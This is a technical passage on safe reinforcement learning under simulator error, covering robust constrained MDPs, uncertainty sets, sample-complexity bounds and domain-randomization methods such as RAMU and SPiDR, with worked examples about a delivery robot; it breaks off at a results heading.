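The simulation lemma assumes that the simulator is wrong by β everywhere and that every error has the worst possible consequences. Most simulators are much better in some states than in others, and an error in a state that the policy never visits has no effect on its cost. The proof still works if β is replaced by an average:

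| C(π) − C⁰(π) | ≤ γβ̄(π)/(1−γ)².

Here β̄(π) is the average transition error over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the simulator, with less weight on later visits. If the simulator is off by 0.001 on only 1% of these visits and exact on the rest, the bound falls from 9.9 to 0.099. As et al. prove a similar inequality using the Wasserstein distance instead.

No policy qualified when both of the delivery robot's routes were in doubt, but a mix of routes can qualify if only the fast one is. Suppose years of records show that the slow route has a crash rate of 0.5%. The fast route has a simulated rate of 1.5%, and its real rate may be as high as 2.5%. If the robot takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips, its overall crash rate is at most 1% and its average trip takes 17.5 minutes.

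The consequences of an error also depend on whether the system can recover. In the two-state example, a single wrong transition leads to a cost at every later step. If the system instead recovered one step after each failure, its expected cost would be about 0.1 rather than 9.0, with the same β. More generally, the error at each step is multiplied by the gap in future cost between the most and least costly states the system could be in. If a policy's future cost differs by at most 2 between any two states, a transition error of 0.001 shifts its total cost by at most 0.2. Simulator errors are therefore most dangerous near states from which the system can't recover.

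Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, faced the same pessimism when they trained policies partly in a learned model. They first derived a condition that guarantees the safety of a policy update, with a penalty for the largest model error in any state. That maximum is intractable to compute, and the penalty could be too heavy for the policy to improve, so they replaced the maximum with an average over the states visited in the model. This change gave up the strict guarantee, and they still had to estimate the average error from the disagreement between several neural networks. On simulated robots, their algorithm needed 10 to 20 times fewer training samples than model-free methods and satisfied the constraints about as well.

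Another weakness of averages is that they depend on the policy. Engineers usually calibrate a simulator with data from the policy they already run, so it tends to be accurate in the states that policy visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for such cases. Its bound has one term for the average model error on the collected data and another that grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Training changes the policy, so a small average error at the start is weak evidence of a small average error at the end.

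### How optimization finds the errors

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-state example to show how training can lead a policy to a simulator's mistake. In the simulator, the shortest path to the goal passes through a state that the policy could never leave in reality.

To put numbers on the idea, suppose that a robot can go from the start to the goal by a long route through two intermediate states, or by a shortcut through one. The simulator and reality differ only in what happens next on the shortcut. In the simulator, the robot moves on to the goal, and in reality it gets stuck for good. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step that begins in the shortcut state has a cost of 1. At γ = 0.99, the results are:

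| Route | Simulated reward | Simulated cost | Real reward | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.970 | 0 | 0.970 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.980 | 0.99 | 0 | 99 |

With a cost limit of 25, both routes look safe in the simulator, so an optimizer picks the shortcut for a gain of 0.01 in reward. In reality, a robot that takes the shortcut never arrives and exceeds the limit by 74 points. The error would not have harmed a policy that kept to the long route. A constraint on simulated cost does not prevent the violation, because the simulated cost is wrong.

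In a more physical example from the same paper, a robot arm has to reach a light bulb. A barrier blocks the direct path, but the simulator omits it. A policy trained in the simulator without restrictions moves straight towards the bulb and hits the barrier. Deng and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a policy to move a point through a maze and then used it to direct a simulated four-legged robot. The policy had learned to pass close to the corners, as a point can, so the robot immediately collided with them.

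Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours policies whose scores are inflated by simulator error, even if the errors are as often pessimistic as optimistic. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. For simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, they prove that the best score found on a finite number of them is, on average, at least as high as the best score achievable over all of them.

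The same thing happens with costs. Suppose that 100 candidate policies all have a real cost of 20, and that the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The policy that looks safest will have a simulated cost of about 15. If the limit is 16, two or three candidates will typically look safe, although none of them is. A larger set of candidates makes this more likely. Sampling error has the same effect, but drawing more samples removes it.

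Pessimistic errors, by contrast, tend to go unnoticed. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* illustrates this with a grid where the reward lies behind a row of obstacles with a single gate. If the simulator wrongly shows the gate as closed, the learner never tries it and so gets no evidence of the mistake. The learner would discover the opposite error, a gate shown where there is an obstacle, by running into the obstacle.

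The paper's algorithm runs the simulator's best policy in the real environment. If the policy does much worse than predicted, the algorithm keeps running it and records the transitions. Once it has enough data on a state-action pair, it replaces the simulator's transition probabilities for that pair with the observed frequencies and plans again. If the simulator remains optimistic throughout these repairs, the number of real episodes depends on how many pairs are wrong, not on the size of the environment.

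The drawback for safe reinforcement learning is that the learner finds each optimistic error by acting on it. The theorem requires on the order of H⁴/ε² real visits to a state-action pair before the simulator is repaired there. For episodes of ten steps and ε = 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, that is about a million visits, ignoring constants. If the simulator fails to predict a crash, the robot would have to crash many times before the error was corrected.

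Yu and colleagues instead restrict the optimizer by starting with a policy trained on real-world human demonstrations and keeping it fixed. Apart from small corrections, training in the simulator changes only how often the robot takes each action the policy can already produce. The optimizer can't learn a movement that works only in the simulator, because the demonstrations contain no such movement. On eight real tasks with a robot hand, the average success rate rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative method.

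Their guarantee rests on two strong assumptions. The simulator must correctly rank all policies that are feasible in reality, and changing how often the robot takes its existing actions must never lead it into a situation that is impossible in reality. The guarantee also covers only reward, not a cost limit. Restricting a robot to actions it already takes may not keep it safe, because an action that is acceptable when rare can be unsafe when frequent. For example, a delivery robot that tosses a coin between its routes already uses the fast one, so under this restriction it could still learn from a faulty simulator to take the fast route every time.

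## Planning for the worst case in a set of possible environments

Lowering the cost limit guards against simulator error, but it subtracts the same margin for every policy, although an error that ruins one policy may hardly affect another. Robust planning works out the worst case for each policy separately. The designer chooses an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition kernels that should include the real one. At its centre is the nominal model P⁰, usually the simulator's kernel. The learner then has to

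maximize min R_P(π) subject to max C_P(π) ≤ d,

where R_P(π) and C_P(π) are the returns of policy π under kernel P, and the minimum and maximum range over all kernels in 𝒫. This problem is a robust constrained Markov decision process, or robust CMDP. Theorists often describe it as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the most harmful kernel. If the real kernel is in the set, a policy that satisfies the constraint has a real cost of at most d.

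### Errors that combine freely

If the uncertainty set can have any shape, even approximating a single policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Most work therefore assumes an (s, a)-rectangular set, in which the adversary picks the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair independently of the others.

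This independence makes planning tractable but also more pessimistic. Suppose a driving simulator has the wrong road friction. In reality, all roads may be equally slippery, but a rectangular set includes environments where one bend is icy and the next is dry, or even where the same bend is icy when the car brakes and dry when it accelerates.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this effect with a small problem. One action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, and a second action has the two probabilities swapped. A learner that doesn't know p can choose between the actions with a fair coin and reach the good state half the time, whatever p is. But if an adversary can choose the probabilities for each action separately, it can make both actions lead to the bad state, and tossing a coin no longer helps.

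In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses independently for each state, but the set can link the actions within a state. The best policy for such a set may therefore have to randomize, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out. For an (s, a)-rectangular set without constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### Three measures of distance

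*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) analyses three common (s, a)-rectangular sets. Each contains all distributions within a radius ρ of the nominal one, but the distance measure differs between sets. The table's last two columns give the smallest radius that covers a simulator error of one percentage point, first for a rare event and then for a common one.

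| Set | Condition for each state and action | 1.5% in the simulator, 2.5% in reality | 50% in the simulator, 51% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|P(s′) − P⁰(s′)\| ≤ ρ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (P(s′) − P⁰(s′))² / P⁰(s′) ≤ ρ | 0.0068 | 0.0004 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ P(s′) log(P(s′) / P⁰(s′)) ≤ ρ | 0.0028 | 0.0002 |

The total variation distance is the same in both cases. Chi-squared and KL divergence compare the change with the nominal probability, so they are much larger when the event is rare. A chi-squared or KL set of radius 0.001 covers the error in the coin toss but not the error in the delivery robot's crash rate, and errors in the probabilities of rare events usually matter more for safety.

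### Working out the worst case

With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the learner can compute a policy's worst-case cost one step at a time. The worst-case future cost V satisfies the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ max Σ P(s′) V(s′) ],

where the maximum is over the distributions that the set allows for that state and action. For rewards, a minimum replaces the maximum.

For a total variation set, the worst distribution is easy to find. Suppose an action leads to states with future costs of 10, 20 and 60, with nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal expected cost is 23. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 moves 0.1 of the probability from the state with cost 10 to the state with cost 60, which raises the expected cost to 28.

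For a KL set, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor that grows exponentially with its future cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In both cases, the learner can search over a single number instead of all distributions. Chi and colleagues describe how to plan this way when there is no constraint. The learner starts from any estimate and repeatedly applies the robust update, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, as in ordinary planning.

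### Two worst cases at once

Adding a cost constraint makes the problem harder, because the worst kernel for the cost may differ from the worst kernel for the reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be described as a machine that earns a reward of 1 and causes wear of 1 at every step it runs. At each such step, the operator may request maintenance, which stops the machine for one step if the request succeeds. The success probability is unknown but lies between 25% and 75%. The worst case for the cost is 25%, because the machine runs more and wears more, while the worst case for the reward is 75%, because the machine stops more often and earns less.

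With γ = 0.5, a machine that never stops has a discounted running time of 2. Let the limit on wear be 1.9. If the success probability were known, the operator could run the machine for exactly 1.9 and earn 1.9. With the uncertainty, the best memoryless policy requests maintenance at 42% of running steps. Its worst-case wear is 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.727. (Ma and colleagues use a stricter requirement in their own numerical example, but no policy can meet it.)

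The Lagrange multiplier on cost that Vaswani and colleagues use for ordinary CMDPs does not work here, because no value of it leads to the 42% policy. Below about 2.45, it is best never to request maintenance, and above that, always to request it. At the threshold, these two policies are equally good, and any policy that requests maintenance only some of the time is worse.

The operator could instead draw one of the two extremes at random before the machine starts and stick to it. If the operator draws "always" 45% of the time, the worst-case wear again averages 1.9 over the draws, and the worst-case reward is 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy always matches such a mixture, but here none does. The difference between 1.727 and 1.755 is the duality gap. Proofs for penalty methods rely on strong duality, which means that this gap is zero. Ganguly and Ghosh cite work by Zhang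 and colleagues that restores strong duality by using a different class of randomized policies.

### A policy that remembers what it has spent

Drawing a policy in advance is not always enough. Ganguly and Ghosh give an example in which the best policy must depend on the costs already incurred. Adapted to the delivery robot, the example is a trip with two stretches. Traffic determines whether the first is fast, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slow, with a reward and a cost of 0. On the second, the robot chooses between fast and slow, with the same rewards and costs. The limit on expected cost is 1.

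In the simulator, the first stretch is fast with probability 0.5. The real probability may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and nothing else is uncertain.

A memoryless policy ignores what happened on the first stretch, so it goes slowly on the second with some fixed probability q. In the worst case for cost, the first stretch is fast 60% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.6 + (1 − q), so q must be at least 0.6 to keep the cost from exceeding 1. In the worst case for reward, the first stretch is fast only 40% of the time, and with q = 0.6 the robot earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

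A robot that keeps track of its remaining budget does better. It goes slowly after a fast first stretch and fast after a slow one, so every trip has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, regardless of traffic. No policy can guarantee more, since reward and cost are always equal in this example.

Without the uncertainty, a memoryless robot could also earn 1 by setting q to 0.5. With the uncertainty, it loses 0.2 because it must prepare for two kernels that can't both be true.

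### An algorithm with a budget in its state

Ganguly and Ghosh turn this idea into an algorithm, robust constrained value iteration, for episodes of H steps. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so a policy can depend on the current state, the step and how much cost is still allowed. In terms of cost, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the nominal kernel from N queries for every state-action pair at each step of the episode, and put an uncertainty set of radius ρ around it.
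2. Start at the last step. For every state, action and remaining budget, compute the worst-case future reward and the worst-case future cost.
3. For each state and budget, choose the action probabilities that give the highest reward while keeping the expected future cost within the remaining budget, plus a small tolerance for sampling error. This takes a linear program with a single constraint.
4. If no action meets that condition, choose the one with the highest reward.
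5. Go back one step and repeat from the second instruction.

The tolerance has the same purpose as the loosened limit in the non-robust algorithm. The budget levels add computation but no samples, because the learner can reuse the same sampled next states for every budget.

For a total variation set, the theorem requires

SAH⁵ / ε²

samples, up to constants and logarithms. For a chi-squared set, there is an additional factor of 1 + ρ. The policy's worst-case reward is then within ε of the best, and its worst-case cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, so this is relaxed feasibility. In the example with 100 states, 10 actions, H = 100 and ε = 5, the bound is 4 × 10¹¹ samples. The non-robust online rate for the same problem corresponds to 4 × 10⁹ transitions.

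However, the algorithm solves a stricter problem than the original. A robust CMDP limits the expected cost only from the start of the episode, while the algorithm is designed to meet the remaining budget from every state. Suppose the robot enters one of two streets with equal probability. Speeding has a cost of 1 in both, but a reward of 1 in the first street and only 0.1 in the second. If the limit is 0.5, the best policy speeds only in the first street and earns 0.5 on average. The remaining budget is 0.5 in either street, so the algorithm speeds half the time in both and earns about 0.275. The reward guarantee therefore can't hold against every policy that satisfies the original constraint, even without uncertainty about the kernel.

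The cost guarantee has a similar weakness. Bad luck can leave no action that fits the remaining budget, and the algorithm then maximizes reward alone. Ganguly and Ghosh argue that such states are very unlikely, but this depends on the problem. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and half of all episodes begin with an unavoidable cost of 1, the robot exceeds its budget in those episodes before it makes any choice.

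The paper's abstract gives the bound as SAH⁵/ε² without distinguishing between the sets, but the theorem for KL sets multiplies the number of samples by a further 1/(ρ²p²), where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. This factor is 4 million when ρ = 0.05 and p = 0.01. The formula in the theorem also contains (SA)², while the sentence after it has only SA, which is a 1,000-fold difference with 1,000 state-action pairs.

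The experiments do not test these bounds, because they use no generative model. Ganguly and Ghosh ran the algorithm with KL sets on two small problems. The first has six states and models a swimmer in a river where both the reward and the danger are greatest at the far end. The algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout and converged after about 50 iterations, while two other methods needed almost 500 to meet the limit. In the second problem, with ten states and randomly generated transitions, the algorithm stayed within the limit in most iterations.

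### Methods for memoryless policies

Most earlier methods looked for memoryless policies. Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) applied a penalty method to robust constrained control with neural networks. Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for large state spaces that bounds the worst-case loss of reward and the worst-case constraint violation at each policy update. Penalty methods add the gradients of reward and cost, which can leave the learner stuck at a bad policy when the two have different worst-case kernels. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, constructed a problem with only two kernels in which the gradients cancel out at such a policy.

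In their alternative, the epigraph method, the learner sets a target for the worst-case reward and measures how far the current policy falls short of the target and how far it exceeds the cost limit. Each update reduces only the larger of these two amounts, so the method never adds their gradients. The learner raises the target if it finds a policy that meets both requirements and lowers the target otherwise. The paper originally proved that this method finds a near-optimal policy after about ε⁻⁴ policy evaluations.

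That proof contains an error, and an erratum now withdraws the main result. In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues published a counterexample to the underlying claim that gradient methods cannot get stuck in a robust MDP. The counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible kernels. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for another. But every small change to the first policy makes it worse under one kernel or the other, so a gradient method that starts there and takes small steps stays there.

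The 2026 paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can find near-optimal memoryless policies for all robust CMDPs with (s, a)-rectangular sets, unless P = NP. Even deciding whether some memoryless policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses many constraints. With a single constraint, the learner can determine whether a safe policy exists by minimizing the worst-case cost, which is an ordinary robust MDP problem.

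The epigraph method may still work well in practice. In the 2024 experiments on randomly generated problems with five constraints, it quickly found policies that satisfied all five at a low objective cost. The penalty method failed to do so in some settings.

Ma and colleagues also avoid penalties. If the policy exceeds a cost limit by more than a set tolerance, their algorithm takes a step to reduce that cost. If the reward has fallen too far below the best value so far, the algorithm takes a step to raise it. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the policy and updates the target.

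After T iterations, the reward falls short of the best by at most the sum of two terms. One is of order 1/√T, and the other is proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the set. The permitted constraint violation contains a similar term. More iterations shrink the first term but not the second, which an earlier version of the paper had left out. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large uncertainty sets.

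Ma and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid with obstacles. Every move succeeded in the training environment, but the robot sometimes slipped in the test environment. The algorithm learned a longer route that stayed safe despite the slipping, while the non-robust version took the shortest route.

### What robustness costs in samples

Theorists know much more about how many samples robust planning requires when there are no constraints. The table shows this number relative to the number for an ordinary MDP at γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ranges run from the best lower bound to the best upper bound. The KL figures assume that the smallest positive transition probability p is 0.01.

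| Set | Radius 0.0001 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared | 1 to 2 | 11 to 33 | about 100 |
| KL | 1 to 2 | 11 to 96 | about 300 |

Each row shows how the number of samples changes as the set grows. Entries in the same column do not represent equally large simulator errors, because the same radius means something different for each set.

Under total variation, robust planning needs fewer samples than ordinary planning. Chi and colleagues give the rate as

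SA / ((1−γ)² max(1−γ, ρ) ε²),

and a matching lower bound shows that it is optimal. At each step, the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability ρ, wherever it is. This makes good and bad states more alike in the long run. Their worst-case values can differ by at most about 1/ρ, instead of 1/(1−γ), so errors in the estimated probabilities do less harm. The price is that the guaranteed reward is lower.

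Chi-squared and KL sets need more samples because their worst case can depend heavily on events the learner rarely sees. The KL figures come from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Early bounds for KL sets contained a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. The best bound before this paper was still 1/(p(1−γ)) times the ordinary rate, or 10,000 times in this example, even for a tiny radius. Wang and colleagues proved that this extra factor disappears when the radius is small enough, as expected, because the problem is then almost an ordinary MDP.

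They also found that learning becomes easy again when the radius is very large. Above log(1/p), which is 4.6 here, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that has a positive nominal probability. The learner then only has to identify the possible next states, not estimate their probabilities. This takes about SA/p samples, or 100,000 for 1,000 state-action pairs, compared with 40 million for the ordinary problem with ε = 5.

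### When reality lies outside the set

All these guarantees assume that the real kernel belongs to the uncertainty set. Samples from the simulator can be used to estimate the centre of the set, but not how far the real kernel is from that centre. Ganguly and Ghosh, for example, assume that the set's radius is known. If the radius is too small, the policy may be unsafe even if the learner has computed the worst case in the set exactly.

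The shape of the set also matters. In the earlier two-state example, the simulator never produces a permanent failure that has a real probability of 0.001 per step, so the policy's cost is 0 in simulation but 9.0 in the real environment, which exceeds the limit of 5.

A KL or chi-squared set does not help here, however large its radius. Both measures divide by the nominal probability, so any kernel that allows a failure is infinitely far from one in which failures have probability zero. Even the largest KL set contains only transitions that are possible in the simulator, as Wang and colleagues' result for large radii implies. The adversary must therefore keep the system in the safe state, and the worst-case cost is 0.

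A total variation set can include the failure. With a radius of 0.001, the worst-case cost is 9.0, and the learner correctly rejects the policy. If the designer chooses 0.0005 instead, the worst-case cost is only 4.7, so the policy passes the robust test but exceeds the real limit by 4.

A designer who prefers a KL set can add a small failure probability to the nominal model. If this probability is 0.0001, a radius of 0.0014 is enough to include the real rate of 0.001. However, the designer has to think of the failure first, and the learner may still not see it. If the learner draws 1,000 samples of the safe state from the nominal model, there is a 90% chance that none of them is a failure. The estimated nominal model then gives failure a probability of zero, and the set around it excludes failure again. This is one reason the bound of Ganguly and Ghosh for KL sets depends strongly on the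 smallest positive probability.

Total variation sets have the opposite problem, since they allow physically impossible transitions. If the radius is 0.001 for every state and action, the adversary can cause a permanent failure with that probability at any step, even when a robot is parked and switched off. Every policy then has a worst-case cost of at least 9.0, so none can meet a limit of 5.

Rectangular sets let the designer choose a different radius for each state-action pair, small where records show that the simulator is accurate and larger elsewhere. This can make the problem solvable again, but the designer needs separate evidence for each radius. For each pair, ruling out a failure probability above 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 real transitions without a failure.

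## Training across many randomized simulators

Searching an uncertainty set for the worst kernel is hard when the policy is a neural network and the simulator is a physics engine. Roboticists usually use a simpler approach, domain randomization. They train one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different physical parameters, in the hope that the real environment resembles one of them. This often works well for reward, but a policy can meet a cost limit on average over the simulators and still exceed it in the real environment. Newer methods therefore make the policy more cautious, either during training or after deployment.

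### How domain randomization works

An early success came from randomizing a simulator's images rather than its physics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that if the training images varied enough, the real world might look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene.

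Engineers now randomize physics as well. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it against the real system.
2. Choose a range for each parameter that remains uncertain, such as friction or joint damping.
3. At the start of each training episode, draw new values from these ranges and keep them until the episode ends.
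4. Train the policy to earn the highest average reward over all these episodes.
5. Run the policy on the real system without further training.

As and colleagues write the version with a cost limit as

maximize E[ R_ξ(π) ] subject to E[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d.

Here ξ is one draw of the parameters, R_ξ and C_ξ are the returns in the simulator with those parameters, and the expectation is over all draws.

### A safe average can hide an unsafe simulator

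Suppose the delivery robot trains in two equally likely simulators, one with dry roads and one with slippery roads. The crash rates are:

| Choice | Dry simulator | Slippery simulator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fast route | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Fair coin | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

With a limit of 1%, the robot can toss a fair coin, because its crash rate averaged over the two simulators is then exactly 1%. But if the real roads are slippery, it crashes on 1.5% of its trips, even though one of the simulators was exactly right.

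The problem remains even if the robot can recognize the road conditions. It can then take the fast route every time on dry roads and half the time on slippery ones. Its average trip falls from 15 minutes to 12.5, but its crash rate on slippery roads is still 1.5%. The low risk on dry roads offsets the high risk on slippery ones, just as safe episodes can offset unsafe ones during learning.

The designer could instead require the policy to meet the limit in each simulator separately, which is worst-case planning with a set of two kernels. A robot that can't recognize the conditions could then take the fast route on only a quarter of its trips.

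### What the theory says about reward

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of M environments, one of which is identical to the real one. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the set, and they bound how much less reward this policy earns in the real environment than the best policy for that environment. They call this difference the sim-to-real gap, though the term usually means something else.

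In that analysis, the policy needs memory because the simulator's parameters stay fixed throughout an episode and the first few steps can reveal them. A robot that slips near the start can infer that the floor is slippery and slow down. Engineers often provide this memory with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

With memory, the loss over an episode of H steps is at most about

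D √(M³H),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The diameter D bounds the expected number of steps the learner needs to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long episodes. If every two environments differ clearly in at least one state and action, the total loss grows only with a power of log H. In the worst case, no policy can keep the loss below order √(DMH).

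The upper bound is weak for short episodes. No policy can lose more than H, the episode length, so the bound is informative only if H exceeds D²M³. With ten environments (M = 10) and a diameter of D = 10, episodes must be longer than 100,000 steps.

The proof compares average losses. Suppose some policy, perhaps one that first identifies the environment, loses at most x in each of the M environments. The policy from domain randomization has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most x. Losses can't be negative, so its loss in any one environment is at most Mx.

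This argument gives very little protection when applied to costs. If the average cost over M equally likely simulators is d, the cost in any one of them is at most Md. The factor M is tolerable in the reward proof because x is small compared with the total reward. But a policy trained in 100 simulators could meet the cost limit on average while having 100 times the permitted cost in one simulator and no cost in the rest.

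The theory also requires D to be finite, which rules out failures from which the robot can't recover. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can be proportional to H, because the robot may make an irreversible mistake while experimenting to find out where it is.

When parameters vary continuously, the bound also depends on how often randomization draws a simulator close to reality. If only one draw in 1,000 is close, its main term is 1,000 times larger than if every draw were. Wider parameter ranges are more likely to include the real values, but they make close matches rarer.

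These bounds all cover only reward. In 2025, As and colleagues extended the theory to cost limits and described earlier theoretical work on domain randomization as limited.

### Giving bad models more weight

Giving more weight to the models with the worst outcomes makes the average more cautious. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this with a method called RAMU. For each state and action, RAMU assumes a distribution over possible transition models, each with its own expected future cost.

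Suppose five equally likely models give future costs of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43. The mean is 20. Conditional value at risk, a standard risk measure, averages only the worst cases, and for the worst two models it is 31.5. At every step, RAMU replaces the mean over models with a risk measure of this kind, treating low rewards the same way as high costs. It still takes ordinary averages over chance events within each model.

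Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can change the weights of the models within certain limits. RAMU doesn't have to search for the adversary's best choice, and it collects data from only one training environment. But the adversary can't add models to the distribution, so changing the weights can't introduce a hazard that every model omits.

### Turning disagreement into a cost

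SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization and changes only the cost. It is based on a variant of the simulation lemma that uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much probability has to move and how far. If a deterministic simulator places a car 1 mm from where it really ends up, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 mm.

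Their bound on the real cost is

C(π) ≤ E[ C_ξ(π) ] + γL/(1−γ) · E[ W_ξ(π) ],

where W_ξ(π) is the average Wasserstein distance between simulator ξ and reality over the states and actions that the policy visits in that simulator. The constant L limits how quickly the expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. If moving the car by 1 cm changes that cost by at most 0.1, L is 10 per metre. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 1 mm per step can then raise the total cost by up to 0.99.

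One way to use the bound is to add a penalty to the cost at each step, proportional to the largest error any simulator makes for that state and action. A policy whose total cost, including these penalties, stays within d is also safe in reality. Unlike a lower limit, the penalty mainly affects policies that enter states where the simulators are inaccurate. The paper multiplies the error by γL/(1−γ) at every step. This is stricter than necessary, because the penalties add up over the episode and γL would be enough.

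Without real data, nobody can compute the penalty, because it depends on the distance to reality. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators:

1. Run the policy in many randomized simulators, as usual.
2. At each step, give the current state and action to n further simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and record the next state each one predicts.
3. Compute the variance of each coordinate of these predictions, and add the variances up to get v(s, a).
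4. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ is the penalty weight.
5. Train the policy with any standard method for CMDPs, using the original limit d.

Suppose eight simulators predict a car's position after a sharp turn. Four predict 1.0 m and four predict 1.4 m, so the variance is 0.04. For a gentle turn, four predict 1.00 m and four predict 1.02 m, so the variance is 0.0001. With λ = 25, the sharp turn adds 1 to the cost and the gentle turn adds only 0.0025, so the policy learns to avoid sharp turns unless they earn a lot of reward.

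The second step requires simulators that can start from a state another simulator has reached, which physics engines allow.

### What the safety theorem assumes

In their main theorem, As and colleagues show that a policy trained with the ideal penalty has a real cost of at most d. The theorem assumes that only the dynamics differ between the simulators and reality, that L is finite for every policy, and that some policy can meet the limit with the penalties included. It does not cover the disagreement v that SPiDR uses in practice.

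A second theorem connects the two. With high probability, the largest simulator error at a given state and action is at most

C₁ v(s, a) + C₂ ε

plus terms that shrink as n grows. This requires three further assumptions:

- The state space is bounded.
- At every state and action, both reality and each individual simulator are within a KL divergence of ε from the average of the simulators.
- The simulated next states always have at least some minimum spread.

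Disagreement among the simulators does not measure the error term C₂ε, and adding simulators does not reduce it. Because the minimum spread keeps v above zero, a large enough λ can cover this term, but it then penalizes every state, including those where the simulators agree. Choosing such a λ safely requires a bound on ε, which depends on the real environment.

The minimum spread also matters because variance squares distances, which could otherwise make the penalty for small disagreements far too low. In the car example, the simulators disagree 20 times as much about the sharp turn as about the gentle one, but the penalty is 400 times as large. As and colleagues defend the minimum-spread assumption by pointing to noise in real systems. But the condition applies to the simulated next states, so the simulators themselves have to include such noise or differ enough in their parameters.

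### Errors that all simulators share

Randomized simulators can all share the same error. Suppose they all omit the permanent failure from the earlier two-state example. They then all predict that the system stays in the safe state, so v is zero, the penalty is zero for any λ and n, and the unsafe policy passes. The assumptions of the second theorem exclude this case because the KL divergence from reality to the simulators is infinite, but the training data don't show that the assumptions have failed.

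As and colleagues give an example in which plain domain randomization fails although every simulator is very close to reality. Two actions lead either to a state with a reward and a cost of 1 per step or to a state with neither. In all the simulators, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 51% and the second with probability 50%. The real probabilities are 52% and 51%. At γ = 0.99, with a limit of 50.49, the policy picks the first action for its higher reward. It exactly meets the limit in simulation, but its real cost is 51.48. Only the second action is safe. (The paper states the example for general values.)

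SPiDR's penalty would not distinguish these two actions, because v is almost exactly 0.25 for both, and very slightly lower for the unsafe one. It is above zero because the next state is random even within one simulator. In noisy simulators, v therefore reflects both disagreement between simulators and randomness within each one.

The penalty may still protect against an error that all the simulators share, because varying other parameters may cause disagreement in the same states. In a simulated task where a cart must balance a pole, As and colleagues found that v was highest near the upright position and for strong pushes. Small differences of any kind matter most there, so a penalty from varying the motor strength may also protect against a wrong pole length. This depends on the task, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

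### Choosing the penalty weight

The theory doesn't give a usable value for λ, so As and colleagues choose it in three steps. They first record the typical size of v in simulation, then pick a range of values of λ for which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. Finally, they test policies on the real system, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the limit.

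The first policy to run on the robot has been trained without real data, so its safety depends on the initial weight being large enough. To choose that weight, As and colleagues suggest relying on knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. Later policies use real data, and each reduction in λ moves the policy closer to the limit, where a few trials can easily give a misleadingly low estimate of the cost.

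### Results on robots and in simulation

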